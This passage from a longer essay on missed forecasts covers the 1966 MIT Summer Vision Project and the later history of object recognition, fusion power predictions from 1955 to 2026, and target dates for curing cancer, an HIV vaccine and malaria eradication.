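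Papert assigned the steps to different people. Some programs would measure properties such as colour and texture. Gerald Sussman was to find connected regions with constant surface properties, while Leslie Lamport's program kept track of which parts of the picture the system had investigated. Other programs would trace the boundary of each region and cut it into segments. A cylinder, for example, might appear as one smooth convex face next to another face bounded by a line, a convex curve, a second line and a concave curve, with the opposite sides parallel. The system would recognise the cylinder using a rule that listed these properties.

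In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. The background would be plain, and each face would have its own uniform colour or texture. In August the group would add complex backgrounds and objects with complex surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then move on to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

"The Summer Vision Project" is a research plan rather than a date forecast. Papert set out steps and target dates but did not say how likely the group was to meet them. His goal of having a program name tools and cups by the end of August was very ambitious, but he was not proposing to solve vision, or even object recognition in general.

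The popular story omits most of this. In 2016 a member of a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, marked the memo's fiftieth anniversary with an email marvelling that MIT had thought object recognition simple enough for undergraduates to solve in a summer. Matthew Turk, in *50 years of computer vision* (2016), replied that this was only partly true. He recalled a class in which Minsky explained that the group was "not so naïve" and had a specific early goal in mind. By this account, Minsky had put Sussman, an undergraduate, in charge to bring in fresh eyes and "shake things up a bit". The account is not strong evidence on its own, because Turk was recalling what Minsky, who had a stake in the story, had told him, but Papert's wording supports it.

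Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing, also wrote about that summer in a note on his memo *Summer Vision Programs*, which he says is of "no technical interest". He did Lisp programming for a vision project at the MIT laboratory, and the memo appears to describe his programs, though he does not remember writing it. So the group did write some programs that summer, but Lamport does not mention how well they worked.

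Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968) reported that by spring 1968 an MIT system could recognise blocks of various shapes and sizes and stack them with a mechanical arm. The group had therefore met at least the brick part of the July target, at most about two years late. The August targets took much longer. The laboratory still listed "a practical real-world scene-analysis system" as a goal in its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* included a section on "Analysing Complicated Objects".

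### Why cups were harder than bricks

In their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called most early attempts at computer vision "rather fruitless". Researchers typically wrote one program to clean up the picture, another to find edges, another to group the edges into objects, and a last one to name the objects. Each program passed its mistakes to the next. For example, if five stages are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only 59% of the time.

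Lighting caused mistakes even in very simple scenes. The group scanned a picture of three dull white cubes against a dark background, lit by a single lamp. The scan picked up the outer edges of the cubes, but also a highlight along the front of one cube, the reflection of another cube in its top, a spot of dirt and the boundaries of shadows. Real edges between two faces of the same colour often gave only a weak signal. A program that looks only at the brightness around one point can easily confuse a shadow with an edge.

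Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, causes a different problem because the visible outline is no longer the object's own. In an interview with Electronics (1967), Minsky said that comparing objects with stored descriptions or pictures would be "disastrous" when something was in the way. His new system would instead form hypotheses from small clues and try to confirm them. Ten months earlier, Papert had planned to identify objects by matching them with a vocabulary.

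Cups are also difficult because they vary so much. One short rule covers most views of a cylinder, but cups can be tall or squat, with or without a handle, and look like rings from directly above. It is very hard to list visible properties that all cups have and all bowls lack. Minsky and Papert concluded that a program could often identify what it was looking at only by using knowledge about the world, from the principles of optics to which objects are likely to be in a room. Bar-Hillel had said much the same about translation.

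### Object recognition since then

Computers could recognise particular objects well before they could recognise whole categories. In 1999 David Lowe, at the University of British Columbia, described a method that finds small distinctive patches in a picture and matches them with patches from stored views of an object. It worked in cluttered scenes, even when something hid part of the object. Papert had treated the writing on a cigarette pack as a complication, but it helped Lowe's method by providing more patches to match.

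Recognising a cup that the computer had never seen took longer. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which became the basis of an annual competition the next year. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including coffee mugs and hammers, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto cut it to about 16% with a neural network trained on 1.2 million photographs. A Microsoft team reached 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised on the categories.

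The Dartmouth proposal had listed neural networks among its topics. But the Toronto network needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1956, so the organisers were probably wrong to think that machine capacity was not the major obstacle.

Lowe's method came 33 years after Papert's memo, and the Toronto network 46 years after. Papert had allowed about eight weeks, so the slippage ratios would be more than 200 for Lowe's method and about 300 for the network. These figures exaggerate the error, partly because sorting ordinary photographs into a thousand categories is much harder than naming a few cups on a laboratory table. But even if someone could have done the easier task by 1980, the August target would have been off by more than a decade.

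Current models name everyday objects well but still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. The models were right 17% of the time on average, and they often gave the usual number instead of the one in the picture. In another 2025 test, Alek Safar's ClockBench, people read analogue clocks correctly 89% of the time, compared with 13% for the best model. BabyVision, a set of 388 puzzles released in January 2026, includes tasks such as following a line through a tangle. The best model at the time scored just under 50%, compared with 94% for adults. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores may be out of date.

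## Seventy years of fusion power estimates

Scientists and officials have been predicting dates for fusion power since 1955, and no working power plant has been built by any of the dates that have passed. Fusion researchers often reply that the predictions depended on funding that never came. That is a fair defence of some forecasts, but not of the early ones, which had no conditions, or of predictions about physics that failed even after governments paid for the machines.

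Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A power plant has to heat this fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius, turning it into a plasma (a gas of charged particles), and keep it dense enough, for long enough, for many nuclei to fuse. Most large projects confine the plasma with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak, while others crush a tiny fuel pellet with lasers. The plant must produce more energy than it consumes. It must also make its own tritium, which is very rare in nature, by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium. John Holdren, a physicist and former science adviser to President Obama, explains in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that these neutrons carry 80% of the energy, weaken most structural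 materials and make steel intensely radioactive, which complicates every repair. To succeed commercially, the plant must also produce electricity that doesn't cost too much.

### Forecasts from 1955 to 1980

Bhabha attached no condition to his twenty-year forecast of 1955, and he seems to have underestimated the heat required. According to Time, he suggested that an accelerator, or even ordinary TNT, might supply the few million degrees needed.

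American researchers were no more cautious. *Fusion* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes predictions from the 1950s that a demonstration reactor would be running within ten years. Researchers thought they could reach the right density, temperature and confinement time relatively easily. They reached a sufficient density in 1953 and a sufficient temperature in 1962. In 1969 Soviet scientists announced that a tokamak had held its plasma for an unusually long time, but nobody had achieved all three conditions at once.

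In Britain in 1958, John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain of results suggesting that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. The project later retracted the claim (Fumento, 2017, *State of the Union*).

In February 1968 the nuclear engineer David Rose estimated that full-scale development of fusion power could begin within five years, and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid (reprinted in Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). If development had begun in 1973, his estimate would have put fusion power on the grid between 1993 and 2003.

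Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1970 that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980, meaning that a reaction would release more energy than it took to create the conditions for it. In 1973 they said they were slightly ahead of schedule. In 1975 officials said the pellet method would break even during fiscal year 1978. By 1979 the Department of Energy expected break-even in the mid-1980s for magnetic fusion and between 1984 and 1988 for pellets.

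In July 1976 the officials running the magnetic fusion programme drew up a plan in which they expected a commercially feasible reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget. They gave no date for a budget that only kept the programme going. They thought fusion would need another twenty years after that reactor to become a widespread source of energy.

GAO concluded in 1979 that past predictions had been "overly optimistic". It told the Department of Energy not to suggest that fusion might become commercial in the near or medium term unless the evidence clearly supported it. The department's officials expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy between 2025 and 2050, which is the only forecast from the period that could still come true.

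Optimism soon returned after GAO's warning. In September 1980 the Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* quoted John Clarke, a senior fusion official at the department, as saying "we are confident we will have a package we can deliver in 10 years". He meant a clearly defined concept for a prototype power plant, which might be built and working by the end of the century. He expected a fusion engineering test facility to be fully operational by 1990. The House of Representatives had just voted 365 to 7 to speed up the programme, and later that year President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century".

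| Forecast | Target | Condition | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy by 1975 | None | No power plant; slippage ratio over 3.5 |
| Rose, 1968 | Power on the grid between about 1993 and 2003 | Full-scale development starts by 1973 | No power plant; ratio over 1.6 even on the later date |
| US officials, 1970 | Scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980 | None reported | Not achieved; ratio over 5.5 |
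| US officials, 1975 | Break-even with pellets in fiscal year 1978 | None reported | 2022, on one definition; ratio about 16 |
| US plan, 1976 | Scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion in 1981 | Any budget above maintenance level | Not achieved; ratio about 10 or more |
| US plan, 1976 | Commercial feasibility between 1990 and 2005 | A matching budget | Not achieved; condition not met |
| US officials, 1979 | Significant commercial energy between 2025 and 2050 | None reported | Still open |
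| Clarke, 1980 | Defined concept for a prototype plant by 1990 | Engineering test facility | Nobody built the facility |
| Engineering Act, 1980 | Demonstration plant around 2000 | A goal, not a forecast | No plant |

The nearest thing to Clarke's test facility is ITER, the international tokamak in France, where research should start 44 years after his date.

### Did the money fail to come?

Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the startup Terra Fusion, defends the forecasters in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. He says that their optimism assumed "adequate and sustained funding", which governments never provided. He adds that during lean periods many researchers moved to other fields and did not return, so the field also lost practical experience. Romero Talamás has an interest in the answer, since his company needs investors, but the 1976 plan shows that officials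 did not invent the defence after they had missed their dates. They called its funding paths "Logics":

| Path | Level of effort | Scientific feasibility | Engineering feasibility | Commercial feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Maintenance only | No date | No date | No date |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, as funds allow | 1981 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1981 | 1991 | 1998 |
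| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1981 | 1985 | 1993 |
| Logic V | Maximum | 1981 | 1985 | 1990 |

So by the planners' own estimates, a maximum effort would have roughly halved the wait for a commercial reactor, from 29 years to 14.

Officials told GAO that they had been following Logic III until recently, but had received 7% less than they requested in fiscal year 1977 and 28% less in 1978. They protected physics funding and cut engineering, including a third of the reactor engineering budget in 1978, and they no longer expected to meet the Logic III dates. Even so, federal spending on all fusion research had grown from about $75 million in 1973 to an estimated $500 million in 1979. Annual spending on magnetic fusion peaked at a little under $500 million in the mid-1980s and had fallen by about half by the late 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation.

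The government never provided the full funding that the forecast of commercial feasibility in 1998 depended on, so the forecast can't be counted as right or wrong. Nobody knows whether full funding would have produced a commercial reactor by 1998, by 2030 or at all.

The scientific feasibility dates are a better test, because the planners gave 1981 for every path except the lowest. They were relying on the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, and the government did build it. Limited funding delayed its completion by less than two years, from June 1980 to March 1982. The reactor ran until 1997 without breaking even. Fumento gives its record output, set in 1994, as 10.7 megawatts, which was about a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma. In 1997, the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts from an input of 24, which was still a net loss.

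A bigger tokamak would probably have broken even, and probably only a lack of money kept anyone from building one. That is much of the reason for building ITER. But the planners had thought the Princeton machine was big enough. If they needed a much larger and more expensive one, they had underestimated both the difficulty of the problem and the cost of solving it.

The defence is weaker still for Bhabha and for the officials of 1970, who do not seem to have made their dates conditional on funding. If that condition could be added afterwards, almost no forecast could be proved wrong, because researchers can nearly always say that more money would have helped.

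Funding also depends partly on results. GAO found that interest in magnetic fusion waned between 1959 and about 1968, mainly because researchers had trouble confining the plasma. Interest rose again after the Soviet tokamak results, and the budget grew rapidly after the 1973 oil embargo, which had nothing to do with the difficulty of fusion. Because problems with the physics can also reduce funding, one can't neatly divide the delay into a part due to money and a part due to physics.

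Forecasting when fusion will arrive also requires forecasting its funding. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government will fund a programme, and an 80% chance that the programme, if funded, will meet its date. The chance of success by that date is then 24%, plus any chance that the problem is solved without the money. A researcher who announces the date without mentioning the 30% chance of funding may be right about the science but will still mislead people.

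### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, used 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 to test whether the estimated wait for fusion power had stayed the same, as it would if forecasters had learned nothing. They separated estimates for the first plant to put power on the grid from estimates for the first commercial plant, and fitted a straight line and a curve to each set. They concluded that the estimated wait was 19.3 years three decades before their study, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years at the time of writing. On this basis they called the old joke that fusion is always the same number of years away "proven wrong, technically speaking".

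Those figures match their curve for the first power on the grid, evaluated at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. The expected dates would then be about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date moved about 28 years later between 1992 and 2012, which is worse than the joke implies, and then stayed the same through 2022. The improvement in the last decade is encouraging, but the data have several problems.

The most serious problem is that Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as estimates. About a dozen of their entries quote some version of "always 30 years away" or "always 50 years away". They recorded a 50-year estimate for a book by the physicist Francis Chen that, according to their own table, was written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". They also recorded a 30-year estimate for an earlier work by Takeda himself that mentions the "longstanding quip" about thirty years. They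 argue that authors who repeat a number probably share the sentiment behind it, but Chen plainly did not. Because the number in a joke doesn't change over time, these entries can also hide real changes in what scientists expected.

There is also only one estimate from before 2000 of when fusion would first supply power to the grid. It comes from a 1989 report, and the quotation, "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", could well describe what people used to think rather than a forecast made that year. The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 therefore depends heavily on one doubtful sentence and on the shape of the curve that the researchers chose.

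Neither of the straight-line trends is statistically significant. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least as steep about 21% of the time for the first power on the grid and 17% of the time for commercial plants. The curves are significant, but the same doubts about the data apply to them. The text also swaps the two slopes from the table of results, giving −0.43 for the first power on the grid and −0.25 for commercial plants. The next sentence of the text uses the correct order, and the error does not affect the headline figures.

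Even if the slopes are accurate, they don't reflect well on the forecasters. If forecasters kept to a fixed date, their estimates of the time remaining would fall by one year every year, a slope of −1. With a slope of −0.25, the estimated time remaining falls by only two and a half years per decade, so the expected date moves back by seven and a half years.

Takeda and colleagues interpret the shorter recent estimates as a sign of progress, although their review measured only expectations. The recent estimates include the plans of private companies, which have reasons to sound optimistic. Takeda himself co-founded a fusion engineering company, Kyoto Fusioneering, as he mentioned when he repeated the findings to Gizmodo in 2026. The review is reasonable evidence that published dates no longer recede as quickly as they once did, but it doesn't show whether anyone will meet them.

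### Current schedules

ITER is a research machine and will not supply electricity to the grid. Its first operating targets were in the mid-2010s, according to *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The project later postponed first plasma to 2020 and then to 2025. Engineers then found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield and decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping. In July 2024 the project's director announced another delay. Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2026) reports that first plasma will now come in 2033 at the earliest, and that operation at full magnetic energy has moved from 2033 to 2036. If research starts in 2034, ITER will have taken 28 years from the international agreement of 2006, about 2.8 times the ten or so years in the original plan.

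World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule. That schedule already includes the earlier delays, though, so this doesn't reduce the ratio by much.

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a smaller tokamak, SPARC, in Massachusetts. It plans to start operations in 2027 and then produce more fusion energy than it puts into the plasma, according to an Interesting Engineering article quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). In 2021 the company was aiming for 2025. At a briefing in July 2026, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said that SPARC was about 80% complete but that he had no update on the completion date, as POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported. Commonwealth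 Fusion Systems (2026) said in June that it expected its first power plant, ARC, to supply electricity to the grid in the early 2030s.

The company has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of all capital that the fusion industry has raised. That implies a total of roughly $13 billion. If fusion companies miss their dates by a wide margin, it will be harder to blame a lack of money.

Helion's promise to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028 has already become vaguer. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now says on the site that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, but does not define the phrase. A Helion executive, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that the plant would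 "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. She said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether beginning operations includes supplying any electricity.

Helion has also weakened the goal for its prototype, Polaris. It originally said that, as soon as 2024, Polaris would produce more electricity than it consumed. The goal is now only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced. In February 2026, Polaris became the first privately built machine to show measurable deuterium-tritium fusion. But in a paper that year, the physicist Timothée Nicolas argued that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion replies that its design recovers electrical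 energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

None of this seems to have put off investors. A week after Neuhauser's report, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the company had added $35 million to its latest round. In October, UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment* still described Helion as aiming to supply power to Microsoft through the grid by 2028. Helion could therefore meet its contract in 2028 without doing what most people thought it had promised.

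Holdren doesn't expect any of these companies to succeed soon. In his Belfer Center essay, updated in January 2026, he wrote that if he were a betting person, he would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050, though he gave no odds. He has long been cautious, but has still had to move his date later. In 1989, a committee he chaired said that large-scale commercial use of magnetic fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later.

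## Cancer, HIV vaccines and malaria: target dates in medicine

Politicians, health agencies and campaigners set most of the famous missed dates in medicine, usually as targets rather than forecasts. But several of them also said they expected to meet their dates, so the dates are still some evidence of optimism. A rare success was the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) planned to achieve in ten years and achieved in less than eleven.

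### Three dates for cancer

On 30 September 1970 the US Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for a crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971) describes the resolution as a statement of national priorities, so the date was a target. It had come from campaigners. In December 1969 a committee backed by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought newspaper advertisements to ask why the country shouldn't try to conquer cancer by its bicentennial. The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing. Farber's statement was a forecast of sorts, but he gave no date.

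A panel of 26 consultants told the Senate later that year that a more intensive effort against cancer would bring "extraordinary rewards", also without saying when. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to find a cure, and compared the task with splitting the atom and reaching the moon. But his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* also warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

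Rettig (1977) writes in *Cancer Crusade* that most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation. Some of the dispute was about who should run the programme, but Rettig also writes that scientists were well aware of how long it takes to turn research into treatments. The bicentennial date is therefore weak evidence that scientists underestimated cancer.

In 1986 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. Meeting the goal depended partly on what people did outside the laboratory. For example, the institute wanted to cut the share of adults who smoked from about a third to 15%, but about 23% still smoked in 2000. Friedman (2009), in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*, writes that it was clear by the mid-1990s that the country would miss the goal. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets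 A Goal* (2003), the institute stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000, after critics accused it of making too many promises.

The American Cancer Society published a similar estimate in a 1996 book, which suggested the death rate could fall 45% by 2013. The rate fell by about a fifth over those years.

The most ambitious date came from Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon who had become the institute's director. On 11 February 2003 he told its advisory board that the institute had accepted a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. He stressed that he had not promised to eliminate cancer itself, since patients might live with it as they do with diabetes. He also treated the target as a forecast. When Miller asked him that May why he had chosen this goal, he answered, "We can do this by 2015" (Miller, 2003, *2015*).

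He argued that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million after a month. As evidence, he said that scientists had published about 130,000 papers on cancer by 1971 and almost 1.5 million by 2003, which implies a doubling about every nine years. At that rate there would be about two and a half times as many papers by 2015, a large increase but not an explosive one. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how many patients survive.

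Other scientists objected at the time. Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian, told The Cancer Letter that ending suffering from cancer seemed to require either preventing all cancer or treating all of it effectively, and that he feared "regret in 2016". The Nobel laureate Paul Nurse later wrote that it was "no good exaggerating what science can deliver", as The Cancer Letter reported. Von Eschenbach was still describing progress towards his target in January 2006, in the National Cancer Institute's *A Glimpse of Things to Come*.

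About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, compared with about 557,000 in 2003. These totals make progress look worse than it was, because a larger and older population has more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. Statisticians correct for this with an age-adjusted rate, multiplying the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a fixed standard population and adding up the results. The rates below use the US population of 2000 as the standard. Rates in reports from the 1970s are much lower, such as 129 per 100,000 people for 1967, probably because they were based on an earlier standard population with a smaller share of elderly people.

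| Year | Event | Cancer deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | National Cancer Act | about 199 |
| 1976 | Bicentennial | about 202 |
| 1986 | NCI sets the goal of halving the rate | about 212 |
| 1991 | Highest rate | about 215 |
| 2000 | Halving due | about 199 |
| 2003 | Von Eschenbach announces his goal | about 190 |
| 2015 | End of cancer deaths due | about 159 |
| 2023 | Recent figure | about 142 |

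Halving the 1986 rate by 2000 would have brought it down to 106, but it fell only 6%. By 2023 it was a third below its 1986 level. The institute had allowed 14 years for the rate to halve, and after 37 years it still had not, so the slippage ratio was already above 2.6.

### Why one cure was the wrong target

People who hoped for a single cure in 1970 had some reason to think cancers might share a cause. Almost a hundred viruses were known to cause cancer in animals, and McKenzie reports that most of a recent $50 million budget increase was for finding similar viruses in people. Viruses cause some human cancers, including nearly all cervical cancers, and vaccines can prevent those. But most American cancers have other causes, such as smoking or chance mutations in ageing cells.

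Different mutations drive different cancers, so a drug that works on one often does nothing for another. Imatinib, approved in 2001, is very effective against chronic myeloid leukaemia because almost every case depends on the same abnormal protein. Most lung and breast cancers don't depend on that protein, so imatinib doesn't help against them.

Cancers also evolve. A tumour one centimetre across can contain a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug could kill all the others and still leave a hundred cells, which would grow into a tumour that the drug can't shrink.

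Giving two drugs at once can help a great deal. If resistance to each drug occurs in one cell in 10 million and needs a separate mutation, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, and a tumour of a billion cells has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such a cell. Doctors cure most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia by combining drugs. But some mutations protect a cell against several drugs at once, and advanced cancers have many more than a billion cells. Von Eschenbach understood the problem, since he said that no single intervention would cure all cancers, but he still thought twelve years would be enough.

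### What Heckler said about an HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She said that a new way of mass-producing the virus should make a vaccine possible, and added, "we hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years" (McGinnis, 1984).

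People have often repeated Heckler's prediction as a promise of a finished vaccine. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough*, a news report from the time, said that researchers might develop a vaccine within two years. Decades later, *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* said Heckler had declared that a vaccine "would be found" in that time. Both claims are much bolder than hers, because testing a vaccine usually takes many years and often ends in failure.

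Heckler was a politician, but her date had some basis. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government information sheet issued the same day, said that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years, which was a more confident forecast than Heckler's hope.

The forecast was a little too early. The first American trial began in August 1987, which gives a slippage ratio of about 1.7. A French immunologist, Daniel Zagury, had tested a vaccine on himself and a few volunteers in Zaire in late 1986, and counting his experiment would lower the ratio to about 1.3. Heckler had also hoped that a blood test for the virus would be widely available within about six months. The government licensed the first one in March 1985, after just over ten months, which also gives a ratio of about 1.7.

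In a speech on 18 May 1997, President Clinton set a target for an AIDS vaccine itself, calling on the country to develop one within ten years. He compared this with President Kennedy's goal of reaching the moon. He said there were no guarantees, but that the question was no longer whether scientists could develop a vaccine, only when. No country had licensed one by 2026, so the ratio for his target is over 2.9.

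### The trials

Researchers have tested several vaccines in trials large enough to show whether they prevent infection. The main ones were:

| Trial | Place and dates | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | Mostly North America, 1998–2003 | about 5,400 | No significant protection |
| VAX003 | Thailand, 1999–2003 | about 2,500 | No protection |
| STEP | Mostly the Americas, 2004–2007 | 3,000 | No protection; more infections in some vaccinated men |
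| RV144 | Thailand, 2003–2009 | about 16,400 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 | South Africa, 2016–2020 | about 5,400 | No protection |
| Imbokodo | Southern Africa, 2017–2021 | about 2,600 | No significant protection |
| Mosaico | Europe and the Americas, 2019–2023 | about 3,900 | No protection |

RV144 is the only HIV vaccine trial that gave much encouragement. In two groups of about 8,200 people each, 51 vaccinated people and 74 people given a placebo caught HIV, so the vaccinated group had about 31% fewer infections. The difference was just statistically significant, but not when the analysis included seven people who turned out to have had HIV before their first injection. HVTN 702 tested a similar vaccine adapted to the strains common in South Africa. When researchers stopped the injections, 129 vaccinated people and 123 people given a placebo had caught the virus. RV144's result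 may have been partly luck, or its protection may not have carried over to a different vaccine and a population at higher risk.

### Why HIV is harder than other viruses

Most successful vaccines imitate an infection that people can recover from. Someone who survives measles is usually immune for life, so a vaccine only has to provoke the same response without the disease. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that this approach fails for HIV because the natural immune response neither clears the virus nor reliably prevents a second infection. An HIV vaccine therefore has to produce a response that hardly anyone develops naturally.

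One reason an HIV vaccine is difficult to make is that the virus varies so much. The enzyme that copies HIV's genes makes roughly one mistake in every three copies, and an untreated patient can produce around ten billion virus particles a day. Almost every possible change to a single letter of the genetic code therefore appears somewhere in the patient's body each day, and the immune system kills the versions it recognises while others multiply. The outer protein that antibodies must attach to can differ by a third between strains from different parts of the world, and sugars cover much of its surface. The vaccine tested in the Mosaico trial combined pieces of many strains to deal with this variety, but it didn't work.

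HIV also inserts a copy of its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Some of those cells stay inactive for years, producing no virus that the immune system could detect. Many vaccines allow a brief infection, which the immune system clears before the person gets seriously ill. But an HIV vaccine has to stop the virus almost completely within days, before it establishes itself in long-lived cells. Researchers also can't use the old method of injecting a weakened live virus, because that infection could become permanent too.

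*Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* concludes that researchers underestimated how complex the task was. Robert Gallo, whose laboratory made the discovery that Heckler announced, disagrees in part. In *A reflection on HIV/AIDS research after 25 years*, he writes that rapid early progress raised hopes of a quick solution, but that scientists experienced with this family of viruses "knew differently". But he wrote this more than twenty years later, and the 1984 information sheet had described the two-year estimate alongside his own group's work. Researchers had seen by 1984 that HIV varied, but they did not find the many variants within single patients until 1986 to 1988, so at least some of the difficulty was still unknown when the government gave its date.

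### HIV prevention in 2026

Since Mosaico failed, much of the research has returned to small, early trials. One approach, germline targeting, uses a series of different injections to guide rare immune cells towards making antibodies that work against many strains. In an early trial by IAVI, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners, 35 of 36 people who received the first type of injection produced the right kind of starting cells. Researchers still have to complete the later steps and then show that the antibodies protect people. In 2025 the US government said it would not renew funding for two large research groups working on such vaccines.

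Meanwhile, a drug has achieved much of what people wanted from a vaccine. Lenacapavir, which American regulators approved for HIV prevention in June 2025, blocks the protein shell around the virus's genes, and each injection lasts six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. In a second trial, mostly of men who have sex with men, two of the 2,179 people who received it caught HIV.

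Lenacapavir is not a vaccine, because it doesn't train the immune system and people lose their protection if they stop the injections, so Clinton's target is still unmet. But if the problem was to protect people without a daily pill, scientists have largely solved it, and the remaining tasks are paying for the drug and getting it to people twice a year.

The drug also makes vaccines harder to test, which could delay an HIV vaccine. Researchers should offer volunteers the best available protection, so fewer of them catch HIV and trials need more people. Suppose a trial needs 100 infections in its comparison group. If 4% of the group catch HIV each year, the researchers need to follow 2,500 people for a year. If a preventive drug cuts the rate to 0.2%, they need 50,000.

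### Control, elimination and eradication

Targets for infectious diseases use three terms that people often confuse. Control means reducing a disease to an acceptable level in some area, which requires continued effort. Elimination means stopping transmission within an area, such as a country, though the disease can still return from outside. Eradication means ending transmission permanently everywhere, after which countries can stop their protective measures.

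WHO certifies that a country has eliminated malaria when the country proves beyond reasonable doubt that local transmission has stopped for at least three years. By 2025 WHO had certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, but the disease is still far from eradicated worldwide.

### Malaria after 1955

In May 1955 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, launched a global programme to eradicate malaria. It relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. A parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for ten days or more before the mosquito can infect anyone, so the programme only needed to make most mosquitoes die sooner than that. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days, but if spraying lowers daily survival to 70%, fewer than 3% do.

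WHO's planners allowed each country about a year to prepare, four years of spraying and at least three years of watching for remaining cases. This was a plan rather than a forecast, and it set no firm worldwide date. Mosquitoes in Greece had already become resistant to DDT, and the planners hoped to finish before resistance spread. They left most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst, out of the programme.

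Resistance spread faster than hoped. Mosquitoes with mutations that helped them survive DDT left more offspring, and some species avoided sprayed walls altogether. From the late 1950s, malaria parasites in South-East Asia and South America also became resistant to chloroquine, the cheapest effective drug. Some countries also stopped spraying too soon. Sri Lanka reported only 17 cases in 1963, but more than 500,000 in 1969 after cutting back its programme.

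In 1969 the World Health Assembly gave up on eradicating malaria within a fixed time and advised countries that couldn't eliminate it to control it instead. The programme still did considerable good. By 1978, 37 of the 143 countries that had malaria in 1950 were free of it, though most of them were in Europe and the Americas, where the disease was easier to stop.

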